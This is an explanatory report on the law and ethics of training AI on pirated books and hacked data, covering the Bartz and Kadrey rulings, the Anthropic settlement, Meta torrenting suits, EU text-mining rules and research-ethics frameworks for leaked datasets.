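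Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, could have won. A model trained on books can help people write vast numbers of new ones that compete with the originals without copying any of their text. A reader who buys a romance novel written by a model may not buy one written by a person. Readers who want a particular author's memoir probably won't be satisfied with a substitute, but less famous writers and practical books, such as gardening guides, could lose many sales. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because one person with such a model can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

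The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered almost no evidence for it. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3. To show dilution, they would have had to establish:

- that Llama, and not just some other model, could write such books
- that those books competed with their own
- how many sales they lost as a result
- how much worse Llama would have been at writing them without copyrighted books in its training data

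The last of these may be the hardest to prove, because it requires a comparison with a model that nobody has built. Meta won, but Chhabria limited the ruling to thirteen authors who "made the wrong arguments". He expected that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in most cases.

### Where the two judges differ

| | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
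| How to judge the download | As a use of its own, at least if the company keeps the copies for other purposes | By its ultimate purpose, which was training |
| A sale lost because the developer pirated the book | Market harm, copy for copy | Too small to outweigh a highly transformative use |
| Competition from books written with AI | Not a harm that copyright law recognises | Potentially decisive, if the authors prove it |
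| Lost licence fees for training | Do not count | Do not count |
| Bad faith | Irrelevant to fair use but relevant to damages | Unsettled, and probably not very important |

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about downloads partly because the facts of their cases differed. Anthropic's staff had written that they would keep everything "forever", whereas the evidence in *Kadrey* tied all of Meta's downloads to training. Chhabria might have been less lenient towards a company that kept a permanent library. But under the stricter rule that Alsup suggested, Meta would still have lost on the many books it downloaded but could have bought.

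Under Alsup's approach, a company can safely train on books it buys and scans, provided that the model doesn't reproduce them for users. Under Chhabria's, buying the books offers much less protection, because the harm comes from what the model can write, not from how the company got its copy. Alsup's test is easier to apply, since a company knows whether it paid. But a pirated copy costs an author one sale, whereas the model could cost them a large part of their income if Chhabria is right about dilution.

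Neither ruling binds any other court, or even another judge in the same district. A decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, would bind the district courts below it. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Chhabria in June 2026 to authorise an appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that they argued the case raised a new question, which courts had already answered in different ways.

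### The *Bartz* settlement

Anthropic and the writers agreed to settle in August 2025, before the trial on the pirated library. By then Alsup had allowed the writers to represent a class, meaning everyone with the same kind of claim. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before costs. Its library held over seven million copies, but the class covers only books that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror, that have a standard book number, and that were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Registration matters because owners generally need it to claim statutory damages, which are fixed by law and don't require proof of loss. Many foreign and self-published writers never register. The court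 preserved claims over any work outside those 482,460.

By 16 April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, a very high rate for a class action. Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time and kept the right to sue. The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, then for $187.5 million, but the judge awarded about $101.6 million. After fees, expenses and a reserve for administration, about $1.38 billion remains, or roughly $2,860 for each listed work before interest. Authors and publishers divide the payment for each work, so a writer may receive considerably less.

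In exchange, the owners give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works, including copying for training. They keep any claims over its models' outputs and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. Anthropic must destroy its original LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror files and the copies made from them, except any that the law requires it to preserve. It said that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. This is consistent with Alsup's finding that it trained models on parts of both, since companies train many models they never release.

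The court received 54 objections and comments. Many writers thought the payment was too low, given that the law allows up to $150,000 per work. Others wanted a trial, licensing schemes, the deletion of Anthropic's models, or their books added to the list. Martínez-Olguín overruled all the objections. She found that those who wanted more money had not realistically weighed the risk of losing, and that the other remedies went beyond what the settlement could provide.

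When the parties settled, Anthropic was asking the Ninth Circuit to review the decision to let the case proceed as a class action. The settlement meant that the appeals court never considered Alsup's reasoning on fair use. Class members who objected can appeal against a final approval, but such an appeal is about whether the deal is fair to the class. The settlement binds only Anthropic and the class members who stayed in, and does not establish that pirating books for AI is illegal or that $3,000 is the right price for a pirated book.

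### Why a company would settle

US law normally allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A jury chooses the amount within the range, and the number of works multiplies it:

| Average award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (usual minimum) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion |
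| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion |

Suppose that *p* is the company's chance of losing at trial and *D* is the average award per work if it loses. Its expected bill is *p* × *D* × 482,460. Ignoring legal fees, settling for $1.5 billion is cheaper whenever *p* × *D* is more than about $3,109. With an average award of $30,000, settling is cheaper if the chance of losing is above roughly 10%. With an average award of $150,000, the threshold is about 2%.

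At $750 per work, by contrast, even a certain loss would have cost Anthropic less than a quarter of the settlement. Anthropic must therefore have thought a much higher award was a real possibility, with good reason. Alsup had noted that bad faith would matter in deciding whether the infringement was wilful, and the evidence showed that staff knew they were downloading pirated books. He had also put Claude's annual revenue at over $1 billion. A verdict near the maximum could have destroyed the company, so it had reason to settle for more than the expected damages.

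The writers had reasons to settle too. A jury might have awarded the minimum damages, or an appeals court might have decided that the library was fair use after all. Martínez-Olguín also noted that courts have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to a large class violate the defendant's right to due process.

A small developer who trained on 1,000 registered books would risk statutory damages of $750,000 to $150 million, and might be unable to pay even the lower figure. Most victims of a data breach could not claim statutory damages for the use of their private messages, because few people register such messages with the Copyright Office.

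### Lawsuits over torrenting

Meta's win on training did not end the *Kadrey* case. Copyright owners have separate rights over copying and distribution, and Meta may have distributed books if its BitTorrent software uploaded pieces of them to strangers. Neither side had asked Chhabria to rule on the distribution claim in 2025. That claim is harder for Meta to defend, because the people who received the pieces were presumably not training language models.

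Meta responds that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. It says BitTorrent was a more efficient and reliable way to get the datasets, and the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk. Rights holders tried to test this by asking how OpenAI and Anthropic had torrented their own copies, but a magistrate judge refused the request. If Meta's argument succeeds, a developer's good purpose would excuse giving pirated books to other people. That would go further than Chhabria's 2025 ruling, which treated helping other people's piracy as a point against the company.

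Much of the dispute in 2026 has been about who at Meta decided to use pirated books. In August a judge ruled that Zuckerberg must give evidence under oath, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits*. Meta's witness on torrenting testified that the company had no BitTorrent policy until 2025 and no record of who had approved the use of LibGen, according to *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases. On 19 October a magistrate judge ordered Meta to identify everyone who decided to download or torrent LibGen and Anna's Archive. The order, described in PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), also requires Meta to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it has since deleted. Meta could have answered most of these questions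 if it had kept a provenance record at the time.

Rights holders are also looking for evidence of uses other than training. In *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*, Van der Sar describes an internal Meta folder called "ML Books" and a staff book club that may have read pirated copies. This matters because Chhabria's reasoning depended on Meta having downloaded the books for training, and a book club reads books for the ordinary purpose that authors sell them for. Meta says it is investigating the folder and that the request came too late. The same article reports a dispute over a former Meta researcher who torrented a dataset containing Books3. The rights holders say he did so while working at Meta. Meta replies that he couldn't remember when he did it and may have done so for himself.

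The first trial over Meta's use of pirated books is due to begin on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). The plaintiff is Entrepreneur Media, a magazine and book publisher. In October 2026, publishers including Elsevier, Hachette and Macmillan joined the plaintiffs in related cases. Chhabria took over three more suits by authors that month, as PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026) reports. Any of these plaintiffs can present the evidence of market dilution that the original thirteen authors lacked.

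Other plaintiffs can avoid the question of training by suing over how a company got its copies. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes pornographic films, sued Meta in July 2025 together with another company, Counterlife Media. According to *Generative AI*, a list of cases by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they allege that Meta used BitTorrent to download and distribute at least 2,396 of their films. They apparently learned of this from evidence in *Kadrey*. A claim like this can succeed without proof that a model trained on the films, because the alleged infringement is the downloading and distribution itself. Meta denied responsibility rather than claiming fair use, saying that individuals had probably downloaded the films for private use.

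A group of authors sued Microsoft in June 2025 both for downloading pirated books and for training on them. Three other writers sued OpenAI and Microsoft that month, adding claims of computer fraud and receiving stolen property to the usual copyright claims, according to Mishcon de Reya. The added claims are closer to the laws on hacked data than to copyright law, and they would be hard to apply to a book because the owner still has the original.

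Leaked data can also help rights holders prove their case. Record labels and independent musicians have sued Suno, a company whose AI system generates songs, over the recordings it trained on. Code taken from Suno in a hack later became evidence about the sources of its training data. Anyone who relies on such code is also using illicitly obtained data, but they have a better justification than most developers, since they need only the few files that show where the recordings came from and may have no other way to find out.

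### Lawful access in the European Union

The EU has no general fair use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large amounts of material for patterns. AI developers generally treat training as a form of text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone copy works to mine them for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, for example in machine-readable code on a website.

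Both exceptions in the directive require lawful access to the work. A developer without it cannot use either exception, however transformative the model is, whereas an American judge may weigh the source of a copy against the purpose of the training. Copyright owners can't opt their works out of scientific research under Article 3, but researchers, including those at universities, still need lawful access, such as through a subscription, a licence or an open-access copy.

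The directive's preamble says that lawful access also covers content that is freely available online. A court would be unlikely to extend this to a shadow library, whose whole purpose is piracy, even if a developer argued that anyone can download from it without paying. That reading would make the lawful access requirement almost meaningless. Cases are harder when an ordinary website contains an unauthorised copy among many lawful pages, because a crawler cannot easily distinguish them.

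The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how. Companies that sign it promise not to get around paywalls and other technical protections when they crawl the web. They also promise not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities in Europe recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

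This promise would cover a crawler that copied books from a well-known shadow library's website. It would not cover a new pirate site until an authority named it, which may take months. The promise also covers only crawling, whereas Anthropic and Meta got most of their pirated books by downloading whole collections, often by torrent. A company that did the same in Europe might follow the wording of the code and still fail the directive's test of lawful access.

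## The moral case for and against using data that someone else stole

Researchers in computer security and political science were using hacked and leaked files long before AI companies trained chatbots, and most of the moral debate is about their work. Thomas and colleagues reviewed how these researchers justified using the files. The reviewers started with papers they already knew, then searched for more and checked which papers these cited and were cited by. They favoured work that raised interesting ethical issues, and they admit that the final selection was subjective.

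For each paper, they noted whether its authors discussed the people affected, possible harms, safeguards, fairness and the public interest. They also noted which justifications the authors gave, whether the paper had an ethics section, and whether an ethics board (a committee that reviews proposed research for harm to people) had approved the work.

Of the 28 papers, 12 had an ethics section and 24 didn't mention an ethics board. Two teams had a board's approval, but only because they were also running surveys or similar studies of people. Two more reported that they were exempt. One of these said its data identified nobody, even though the data included email and IP addresses. No team had obtained consent from the people in the data. The field as a whole may well do worse, because Thomas and colleagues chose papers partly for their discussion of ethics.

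### Five common justifications

Thomas and colleagues call it a poor argument to defend using a dataset on the grounds that others have already published work on it. The earlier work may also have been unethical, and a new study may do something different with the data. The argument is tempting in machine learning because researchers compare methods by testing them on the same datasets. Earlier work on a dump such as RockYou therefore gives later teams a practical reason to use it, but doesn't make using it ethical.

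Researchers can apply a new technique to public data and reveal something that nobody could see before, such as who wrote an anonymous post. This weakens another common defence, that the data is already public. How the data is used also matters. LeakedSource sold leaked passwords to anyone who paid, and police arrested its operators. Have I Been Pwned holds the same kind of data, but it only tells people whether their own details have leaked and never gives out passwords.

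Researchers also argue that the harm has already happened and that their work adds none. This can be true only if they store the data securely and identify nobody. It is never true for some material, such as images of child abuse. Many people regard each viewing of such an image as a further abuse of the victim, however careful the viewer is.

The fourth argument is that criminals already use the data, so defenders must study it too. Thomas and colleagues accept this if the research prevents harm without creating greater harm. Whether a password-guessing model meets this condition depends largely on who can get it, since an administrator could use it to reject weak passwords and a thief could use it to guess them.

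Finally, researchers say that they could not do the work without the data. The reviewers think this might be a good justification if the work benefits the public enough and does no additional harm. But researchers can easily exaggerate their need. In 2012 an anonymous person took control of 420,000 devices that still had default passwords and used them to scan the whole internet. Researchers didn't need the results when they appeared, because they could legally run better scans themselves. The scan became harder to replace later, as a record of the internet in 2012, but technical errors limit its value even for that.

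### Wrong by default, with six conditions

According to EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, Ienca and Vayena consider research with hacked data unethical by default because it violates people's privacy and their right to give or refuse consent. They allow exceptions if a formal ethics assessment finds that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021) summarises their six conditions, which are roughly as follows:

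1. The research has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms.
2. The researchers could not have collected the data by conventional methods.
3. Anyone the data identifies has given explicit and informed consent. If that is impossible, the risk must be minimal and the benefits obvious.
4. The researchers keep a record of how and where they got the data.
5. They protect people's privacy and security, and say openly if they used identifiable data without consent.
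6. An ethics board reviews the project.

Ienca gave a stricter version in an ETH News interview, *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*. He said that a project must not put anyone at greater risk than the hack already had, and that researchers must anonymise the data even if the names are public. His version would rule out a project with large benefits that slightly raises the risk to a few people, while weighing benefits against harms could permit it.

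Nobody can ask millions of account holders for permission, so most projects will have to rely on the exception to the consent condition and show that the risk is minimal. Researchers who want to use the data are badly placed to judge that risk, and Ienca thinks an ethics board should decide whether they have met the other five conditions.

### A refusal and an approval

The Patreon case shows how hard it can be to say whether researchers need a dataset. In *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data*, Poor and Davidson (2016) say they disagreed at first about using the hacked data. One of them thought it was now as public as a newspaper archive. They asked a mailing list of internet researchers for advice, and nobody who replied would have used the data without reservations.

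They eventually listed three arguments for using the data and six against. One argument in favour was that they couldn't get the data any other way, and one against was "We want this data, but we don't need it." These seem to conflict, but both were partly true. Scraping the site could give them most of the same information, but it might miss some projects, which would make their conclusions less certain. They accepted that uncertainty, which was reasonable for a study of crowdfunding because a less precise answer was unlikely to harm anyone.

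Waldek and colleagues reached the opposite decision about two hacked datasets on far-right extremism, and their university's ethics board approved the project. One dataset came from Iron March, a neo-fascist forum with more than 1,500 accounts. The forum went offline in 2017, and somebody published its entire database two years later. The other contained over 40 million posts from Gab, a social network with little moderation. The group that holds the Gab data releases it in full only to journalists and researchers whose identity it has checked. The team wanted to know whether people's online behaviour and language could show that they were moving from extreme beliefs towards violence.

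A team that wanted to use data from Iron March and Gab applied Ienca and Vayena's six conditions. It had a stronger case for needing the data than the Patreon study did. Iron March no longer existed, Gab had begun blocking scrapers, and the Gab data included private posts that scraping would not have captured. To protect users, the team planned to replace usernames with codes, study patterns instead of individuals, and avoid direct quotations.

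The researchers argued that asking users for consent would do more harm than not asking. They would first have had to identify the users. Some users might since have left the movement, and a message about their old posts could shame them or even draw them back in. Others might threaten the researchers. The board agreed to waive consent.

These are good reasons, but the team also pointed out that users would probably refuse to take part in research that was bad for their cause. An expected refusal is normally a reason to leave people out of a study. It can justify a waiver here only if people who organise violence against others have a weaker right to refuse research aimed at preventing it. This is plausible for Iron March's organisers but much less so for an ordinary Gab user who never supported violence.

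Waldek and colleagues acknowledge some remaining risks. Others have already published some users' identities, and anyone with another copy of the data might match the coded names to real accounts. The paper is the team's own account of a decision in its favour, so it shows that a board can approve such work but not how often boards do.

### The dispute over WikiLeaks

Political scientists have argued for years about using the US government documents that Chelsea Manning leaked. Michael (2015), in *Who's Afraid of WikiLeaks?*, argues that researchers "can and should" use leaked information, and that the methodological, ethical and legal problems are not serious obstacles. He wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that the diplomatic cables let him study early trade negotiations, in which US diplomats used a great deal of bargaining power to seek concessions for a few industries.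 He also reported that the journal *International Studies Quarterly* had a provisional policy of not handling papers that used leaked documents if doing so might count as mishandling classified material.

O'Loughlin (2016), in *The Perils of Self-Censorship in Academic Research in a Wikileaks World*, attributes researchers' reluctance to use leaked data mostly to self-censorship. He says nobody can reliably know the reasons for it, though worries about careers or prosecution probably play a part and approval of government secrecy may be the stronger motive. He and his colleagues had used the leaked military logs from Afghanistan to check another database of violent events, and the two matched well. They shared their code but not the logs. By mid-2016 he knew of nobody the government had punished for publishing such research. He also sees a double standard in the US military giving similar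 data to selected academics. The military's sharing suggests that the leaked contents were fit for research, but it doesn't address the objection to using data without permission. Another analyst, Drew Conway, stopped working with the logs because he thought WikiLeaks had been careless with the names in them.

*The Provenance Problem* (Darnton, 2021) makes the main case against using stolen data. Darnton searched 20 leading journals and found 116 articles from 2010 to 2020 that cited leaked material directly. Of these, 64 were peer-reviewed and used US diplomatic cables, and none of them expressed ethical reservations or defended the choice. Of the articles whose cables could be identified, half cited only one. Darnton doubts that authors always needed a leaked document for such limited evidence. His findings also suggest that scholars avoided the material less than O'Loughlin believed, although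 nobody can count the projects that researchers quietly abandoned.

He advises leaving leaked files out when in doubt and relying on reputable news reports about them. Professional editors have usually checked the documents, asked the people concerned for comment and published only what they think the public needs to know. An AI developer could follow the same advice and train a model on licensed news coverage of what the Panama Papers revealed, rather than on the law firm's files.

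Between these positions, Boustead and Herr apply the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of principles for research on people, to leaked documents. Its principles are respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. Researchers who follow them must first consider how the data was collected and how it got out. People who spoke in confidence can still expect privacy after a stranger publishes their words. The person who released the files may also have altered them or held some back. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War but withheld the volumes on peace talks. A model trained on a partial leak would learn a distorted account, and its users would have no way to notice.

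Darnton considers these protections useful but insufficient. Removing a name from a quotation does little good if readers can search for the original document. He also thinks that focusing on careful handling distracts researchers from asking whether they should have the files at all.

### Complicity and the incentive to steal

Darnton hopes no scholar would hack a government's computers for a research project, so he asks why many are comfortable using documents that someone else stole. He thinks that using sources taken against people's will makes a researcher complicit after the fact.

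Complicity seems to be a matter of degree. A person who commissions a theft, pays the thief or helps to spread the files contributes to the wrong. Someone who downloads a copy ten years later contributes almost nothing, but may still seem to condone the theft by treating the file as an ordinary resource. Naming the source openly and explaining why the work needed it can reduce that impression. Most of the 64 articles Darnton examined did not do this. In 37 of them, readers had to check the notes, references or appendices to learn that the sources were leaked.

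One argument against using stolen data is that it could encourage future theft. Research Whisperer's *ethics in an age of data breaches* (2018) warns that if ethics boards ignore breached data, unethical researchers might pay hackers to take the data they want and release it to the public. The researchers could then download it like anyone else, and the file would look no different from any other public dump.

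Whether using stolen data encourages more theft depends on what thieves expect to gain. The hackers who broke into Ashley Madison did not do it to supply academic research, so refusing to write a geography paper using the data would not have stopped them. AI companies are different because they want data in bulk and can pay for it. If thieves learned that developers would buy private conversations without asking where they came from, they would have a new reason to steal them. Judge Chhabria raised a similar concern in *Kadrey* about developers who support shadow libraries.

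Palaeontologists have faced this problem with fossils in amber from Myanmar, where the trade has given money and power to violent groups. Darnton reports that the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology called on journals to ban research on newly acquired Burmese amber. Such a ban removes the reward for future wrongdoing but still allows research on older specimens. A similar rule might work for breach dumps. Researchers could keep using RockYou but refuse anything stolen after an agreed date. The date would have to stay fixed, because thieves who expected it to move would still have a reason to steal.

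### Consent and the comparison with Nazi experiments

Some critics think a lack of consent matters even if nobody suffers any further harm. Bioethics Today's *Ashley Madison & Using Stolen Data* holds that respect for individuals requires both their consent and an ethics board's approval, even after their names have become public. The post suggests that, at most, it might be acceptable for a social scientist to use data that identifies nobody. Even pooled figures can do harm, since a report that a certain percentage of Vatican employees use sex sites casts suspicion on all of them.

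Ethicists most often compare hacked data with the results of Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Waldek and colleagues quote the ethicist Post, who wrote in 1991 that using those results without consent is "to violate the violated anew". Some ethicists reject any use of them, while others would allow it if the results were scientifically sound and could save lives.

Ienca told ETH News that scientists agree such experiments should never take place, but that it is harder to say what others may do with the results, because they took no part in the experiments. He thinks his conditions could in principle apply to both cases.

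Hacked data is easier to defend than data from the experiments, however, for two reasons. The experiments involved torture and murder, which are far worse than a data breach. Their data also existed only because of those crimes, whereas a hacker copies records that people had made for ordinary reasons.

On the other hand, most victims of a data breach are still alive, and a new use of their data can hurt them. A doctor who consults the results of Nazi experiments can't injure the prisoners again, but if a model reveals someone's medical messages, that person can lose their job. Those who would permit the use of Nazi data also usually have in mind a treatment that saves lives, and few commercial models offer a comparable benefit.

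### What changes when the data trains a model

In a conventional study, researchers can keep the stolen data on one encrypted computer, count or compare what is in it, and publish only the totals, so readers never receive the data itself. A trained model may contain pieces of the data in its parameters, and any copy of the model would contain them too. If the developer publishes the model for download, other people can store it, modify it and build it into products without knowing that it memorised anything. Publishing the model could therefore amount to sharing part of the stolen data, which careful researchers avoid. Thomas and colleagues recommend sharing illicit data only with researchers who accept legal or practical limits on its use, but a developer cannot restrict access in this way once anyone can download the model.

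People also lose the chance to withdraw. Early guidance on research with computer data emphasised the right to do so, and a researcher who receives a request can delete the person's row and rerun the analysis. A developer can delete the row from the training file, but that doesn't change the existing model, and retraining a large model is very expensive. Most people would never make a request anyway, because they don't know that the model was trained on their data.

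The ethical conditions are also harder to apply to a general-purpose model because it has no specific research question. A team that studies passwords can say what it hopes to learn and why it needs real ones. A developer who adds a leaked database to trillions of tokens of other text can rarely show that the database made a noticeable difference, so it is hard to argue that using it was necessary or that the benefits outweighed the harm. Pirated books are a partial exception, since large collections of books do improve models, but developers could have bought many of them.

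Language models also raise the risk from old leaks, even those nobody trains on. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used the Enron emails to test what a criminal could learn from a large collection of private files. A language model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard scanning tool, and a larger share of its findings were correct. A more capable model read each employee's messages together and identified private relationships, including an affair. A keyword search would not reliably find the affair, because the evidence was spread over many messages. Analysing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, but Carlini and colleagues expected the price to fall.

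This experiment weakens the argument that using an old leak does no additional harm. The people in a dump of half a million emails used to have some protection because few criminals would read them all. Software can now read them, so a researcher who cleans up an old dump and republishes it may expose people nobody had noticed. But the models in the experiment were reading files that the researchers gave them, not recalling training data, so a developer who declines to train on a dump doesn't stop someone else from searching it this way.

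### Three datasets under the same conditions

The conditions of Ienca and Vayena give very different results for a password list without usernames, the Panama Papers and the Ashley Madison records:

| Condition | Password list | Panama Papers | Ashley Madison records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Better defences against guessing | Exposes tax evasion and shows whether tax laws work | Modest for most studies |
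| No other source | Mostly true | Mostly true | Often false, since researchers can survey volunteers |
| Consent | Impossible, as there is nobody to contact | Unrealistic, as wrongdoers would refuse | Dangerous to request, as a message could expose someone |
| Record of origin | Clear for a well-known breach | Clear from the newspaper onwards, though the source is anonymous | Clear |
| Privacy | Fairly easy to protect | In conflict with the purpose, which may require names | Very hard to protect |
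| Board approval | Likely with safeguards | Likely for work on public figures or totals | Plausible only for pooled data |

The moral case for using stolen data is strongest for the password list. Researchers have looked for lawful substitutes, and in 2016 they persuaded Yahoo to release figures on how often passwords recurred among 70 million users, as Poor and Davidson mention. Such figures help measure how predictable people's passwords are, but a model that guesses passwords has to be trained on the passwords themselves. It mainly needs to learn common habits, so its makers can remove lines that contain full names or phone numbers without losing much. This defence covers a small model for security research but not a general chatbot, which doesn't need anyone's password.

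The Panama Papers have the greatest public value. According to Thomas and colleagues, Europol used them to identify 3,500 criminals among the law firm's clients. Economists used them to estimate that the leak had reduced the value of 397 companies by $135 billion, and to test whether new tax laws had changed the use of offshore companies. But some clients had done nothing wrong, and a model is a poor way to distinguish them from those who had. It might memorise that a name was in the files but not why, and its output might suggest that an innocent person had evaded tax. A search tool that shows a journalist the original document would serve the public interest better, and its operator could correct or delete an entry.

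Using the Ashley Madison records is the hardest to defend. After the hack, people tried to expose the site's users, and Waldek and colleagues report that the consequences included broken relationships, suicides, and imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality. They found only one academic study that had used the data, a 2018 paper on where in the United States the site's users lived. The researchers removed identifying details and acknowledged the harm users had already suffered. A study of regional totals can meet most of the six conditions, though it is debatable whether this one was needed. Training a chatbot on the raw records would meet almost none of them. Even a false statement by the chatbot that a named person had been a member could end a marriage, and that person could not easily disprove it.

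## What ethics boards and security conferences require

Ienca and Vayena want an ethics board to decide whether a project that uses hacked data meets their conditions. A board normally reads a research plan before the work starts. Its members ask who the research could harm, whether those people have agreed to take part, how the researchers will protect their information, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. They can ask for changes or refuse permission. Projects that use breach data often avoid this scrutiny because the researchers or the board decide that the rules don't require it.

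### How breach data escapes review

In the United States, boards follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule. It covers research on people, even if the researchers never meet them and only use private information that identifies them. But it exempts much research on publicly available information, which makes sense for a politician's speeches or published court records. A researcher with a breach dump can try to claim this exemption by pointing out that anyone can download the file. If the file has no usernames, the researcher can also argue that it identifies nobody and that the rule doesn't apply at all.

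Some ethics boards have exempted personal details in leaked data, however sensitive, because the details were now public. A researcher described such approvals in a post to a mailing list for internet researchers, *irb approach to data like panama papers / wikileaks / etc?*

Boards may also overlook the people in a dataset because they are used to patients and volunteers who take part in person. The University of Wolverhampton's *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin* warns that projects using such data can pass review as "just a dataset". Thomas and colleagues advise researchers to think of "human participants" rather than "human subjects", presumably so that they count everyone whose records are in the file. They also think the reasons papers gave for being exempt from ethics review point to faults in the boards' procedures.

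Review is harder to avoid in some other countries. Waldek and colleagues had to get approval because Australian privacy law treats political opinions and religious beliefs as sensitive, even in data already online. Their board had little guidance because Australia's national statement on research ethics does not mention hacked data. The team also found the statement's nine criteria for waiving consent hard to apply. One requires "sufficient" protection of privacy, which is difficult to promise when other copies of the data are still circulating.

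### The 2012 panel

In 2012 a workshop on ethics in computer security debated whether researchers may use stolen data. Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues recorded the speakers' positions in *It's Not Stealing If You Need It*. One panellist, David Dittrich, who sat on an ethics board at the University of Washington, said that private data stolen in a break-in and put on a public website "is still private data". Later writers mostly cite this sentence. *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data* (Boustead and Herr, 2020) treats it as the conclusion of earlier discussions rather than one panellist's view.

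Dittrich based his view on the Common Rule, under which private information includes anything that a person provided for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect to stay private. A later theft doesn't change what the person expected. For this reason, he thought a stolen database of subscribers would probably need review, and the RockYou list might. He admitted that it was unclear whether a given board would give more weight to this definition or to the exemption for public data.

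Dittrich's university defined public datasets as files that investigators or data suppliers had prepared "with the intent of making them available for public use". A hacker's dump would hardly fit that definition. The university kept a list of more than two dozen public datasets that needed no review, and researchers could nominate others. Dittrich also stressed that the board, not the researcher, decides whether a project is exempt. A researcher who bypasses the board risks having to stop the work or withdraw a publication.

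Stuart Schechter, another panellist, thought the exemption was too generous. He imagined researchers who find thousands of stolen medical records online and use them to train a model that predicts a degenerative mental illness. Anyone could then run the model on the same records and learn which patients were likely to have the illness, including some whom no doctor had diagnosed. Publishing the model while the records were still in circulation would cause this harm even though the researchers had named nobody. Schechter proposed that researchers go ahead only if they could reasonably expect the great majority of the victims to agree, and if the social benefits outweighed the harms. He would exempt public data from review only if the people in it had consented to its publication.

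The other two speakers were more open to using stolen data but wanted limits. Joseph Bonneau, who had studied leaked passwords, suggested borrowing the rules of researchers who look for security flaws: doing no harm, telling the affected company, and asking outsiders to review the plan. His example of avoiding harm was removing the usernames from a password file. Sonia Chiasson would accept a study only if it could not conceivably harm the victims, even if many other people would benefit. She also asked whether researchers should have to make a reasonable effort to get consent afterwards, since a dump often contains email addresses.

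### The Menlo principles applied to leaked data

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is the usual ethical reference for computer security research. It adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, to the three in the Belmont Report. The department has since archived it, but security conferences still refer authors to it.

Respect for persons normally means asking for consent. Researchers can't do this for most breach dumps, so a board has to consider what the people in the data would probably have said, and Schechter's test can help. Most account holders might well accept a study that helps websites reject weak passwords, but few would agree to let a company train a chatbot on their private messages. The principle also gives researchers a reason to delete a person's record on request, even if the law doesn't oblige them to.

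Beneficence requires researchers to reduce possible harms and weigh any that remain against the benefits. For a trained model, this assessment has to cover the years after publication, when strangers may be using the model.

The third principle, justice, concerns who bears the risks of research and who benefits. People end up in a breach dump because a hacker found a weakness in a particular website, which is not a fair basis for choosing research participants. If a developer trained a mental health chatbot on a hacked support forum, the forum's members would bear the risk while users everywhere benefited. Some uses could also harm a whole group, as in Schechter's example of researchers using stolen health records to associate a racial minority with undesirable genetic traits.

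Respect for law and public interest calls for legal checks and openness about methods. But naming the source of stolen data precisely may help readers find it. The University of Wolverhampton recommends describing the source without sharing the data, which seems a reasonable compromise for a well-known dump. For an obscure one, researchers could give the exact location only to the ethics board and the reviewers.

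The principles can conflict. A study of leaked passwords may do well on beneficence but poorly on respect for persons, since nobody agreed to take part. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, told authors in this position to explain which course they chose and why. It added that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it.

### What one university tells its reviewers

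Waldek and colleagues found very little guidance on hacked data, which makes the Wolverhampton document unusual. It mainly summarises the work of Thomas and colleagues. Applicants must identify three groups: the people in the data, intermediaries such as service providers, and people essential to the research, such as the leaker. They then answer questions about consent, harm, safeguards, fairness to social groups and the public interest.

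How the university judges past research depends heavily on how the researchers handled the data. It accepts work on leaked databases from "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee, because no other reliable record of the attacks existed and the researchers took precautions. The reviewed research on hacked underground forums had a purpose in the public interest, but the university considers none of it ethical because no paper mentioned safeguards.

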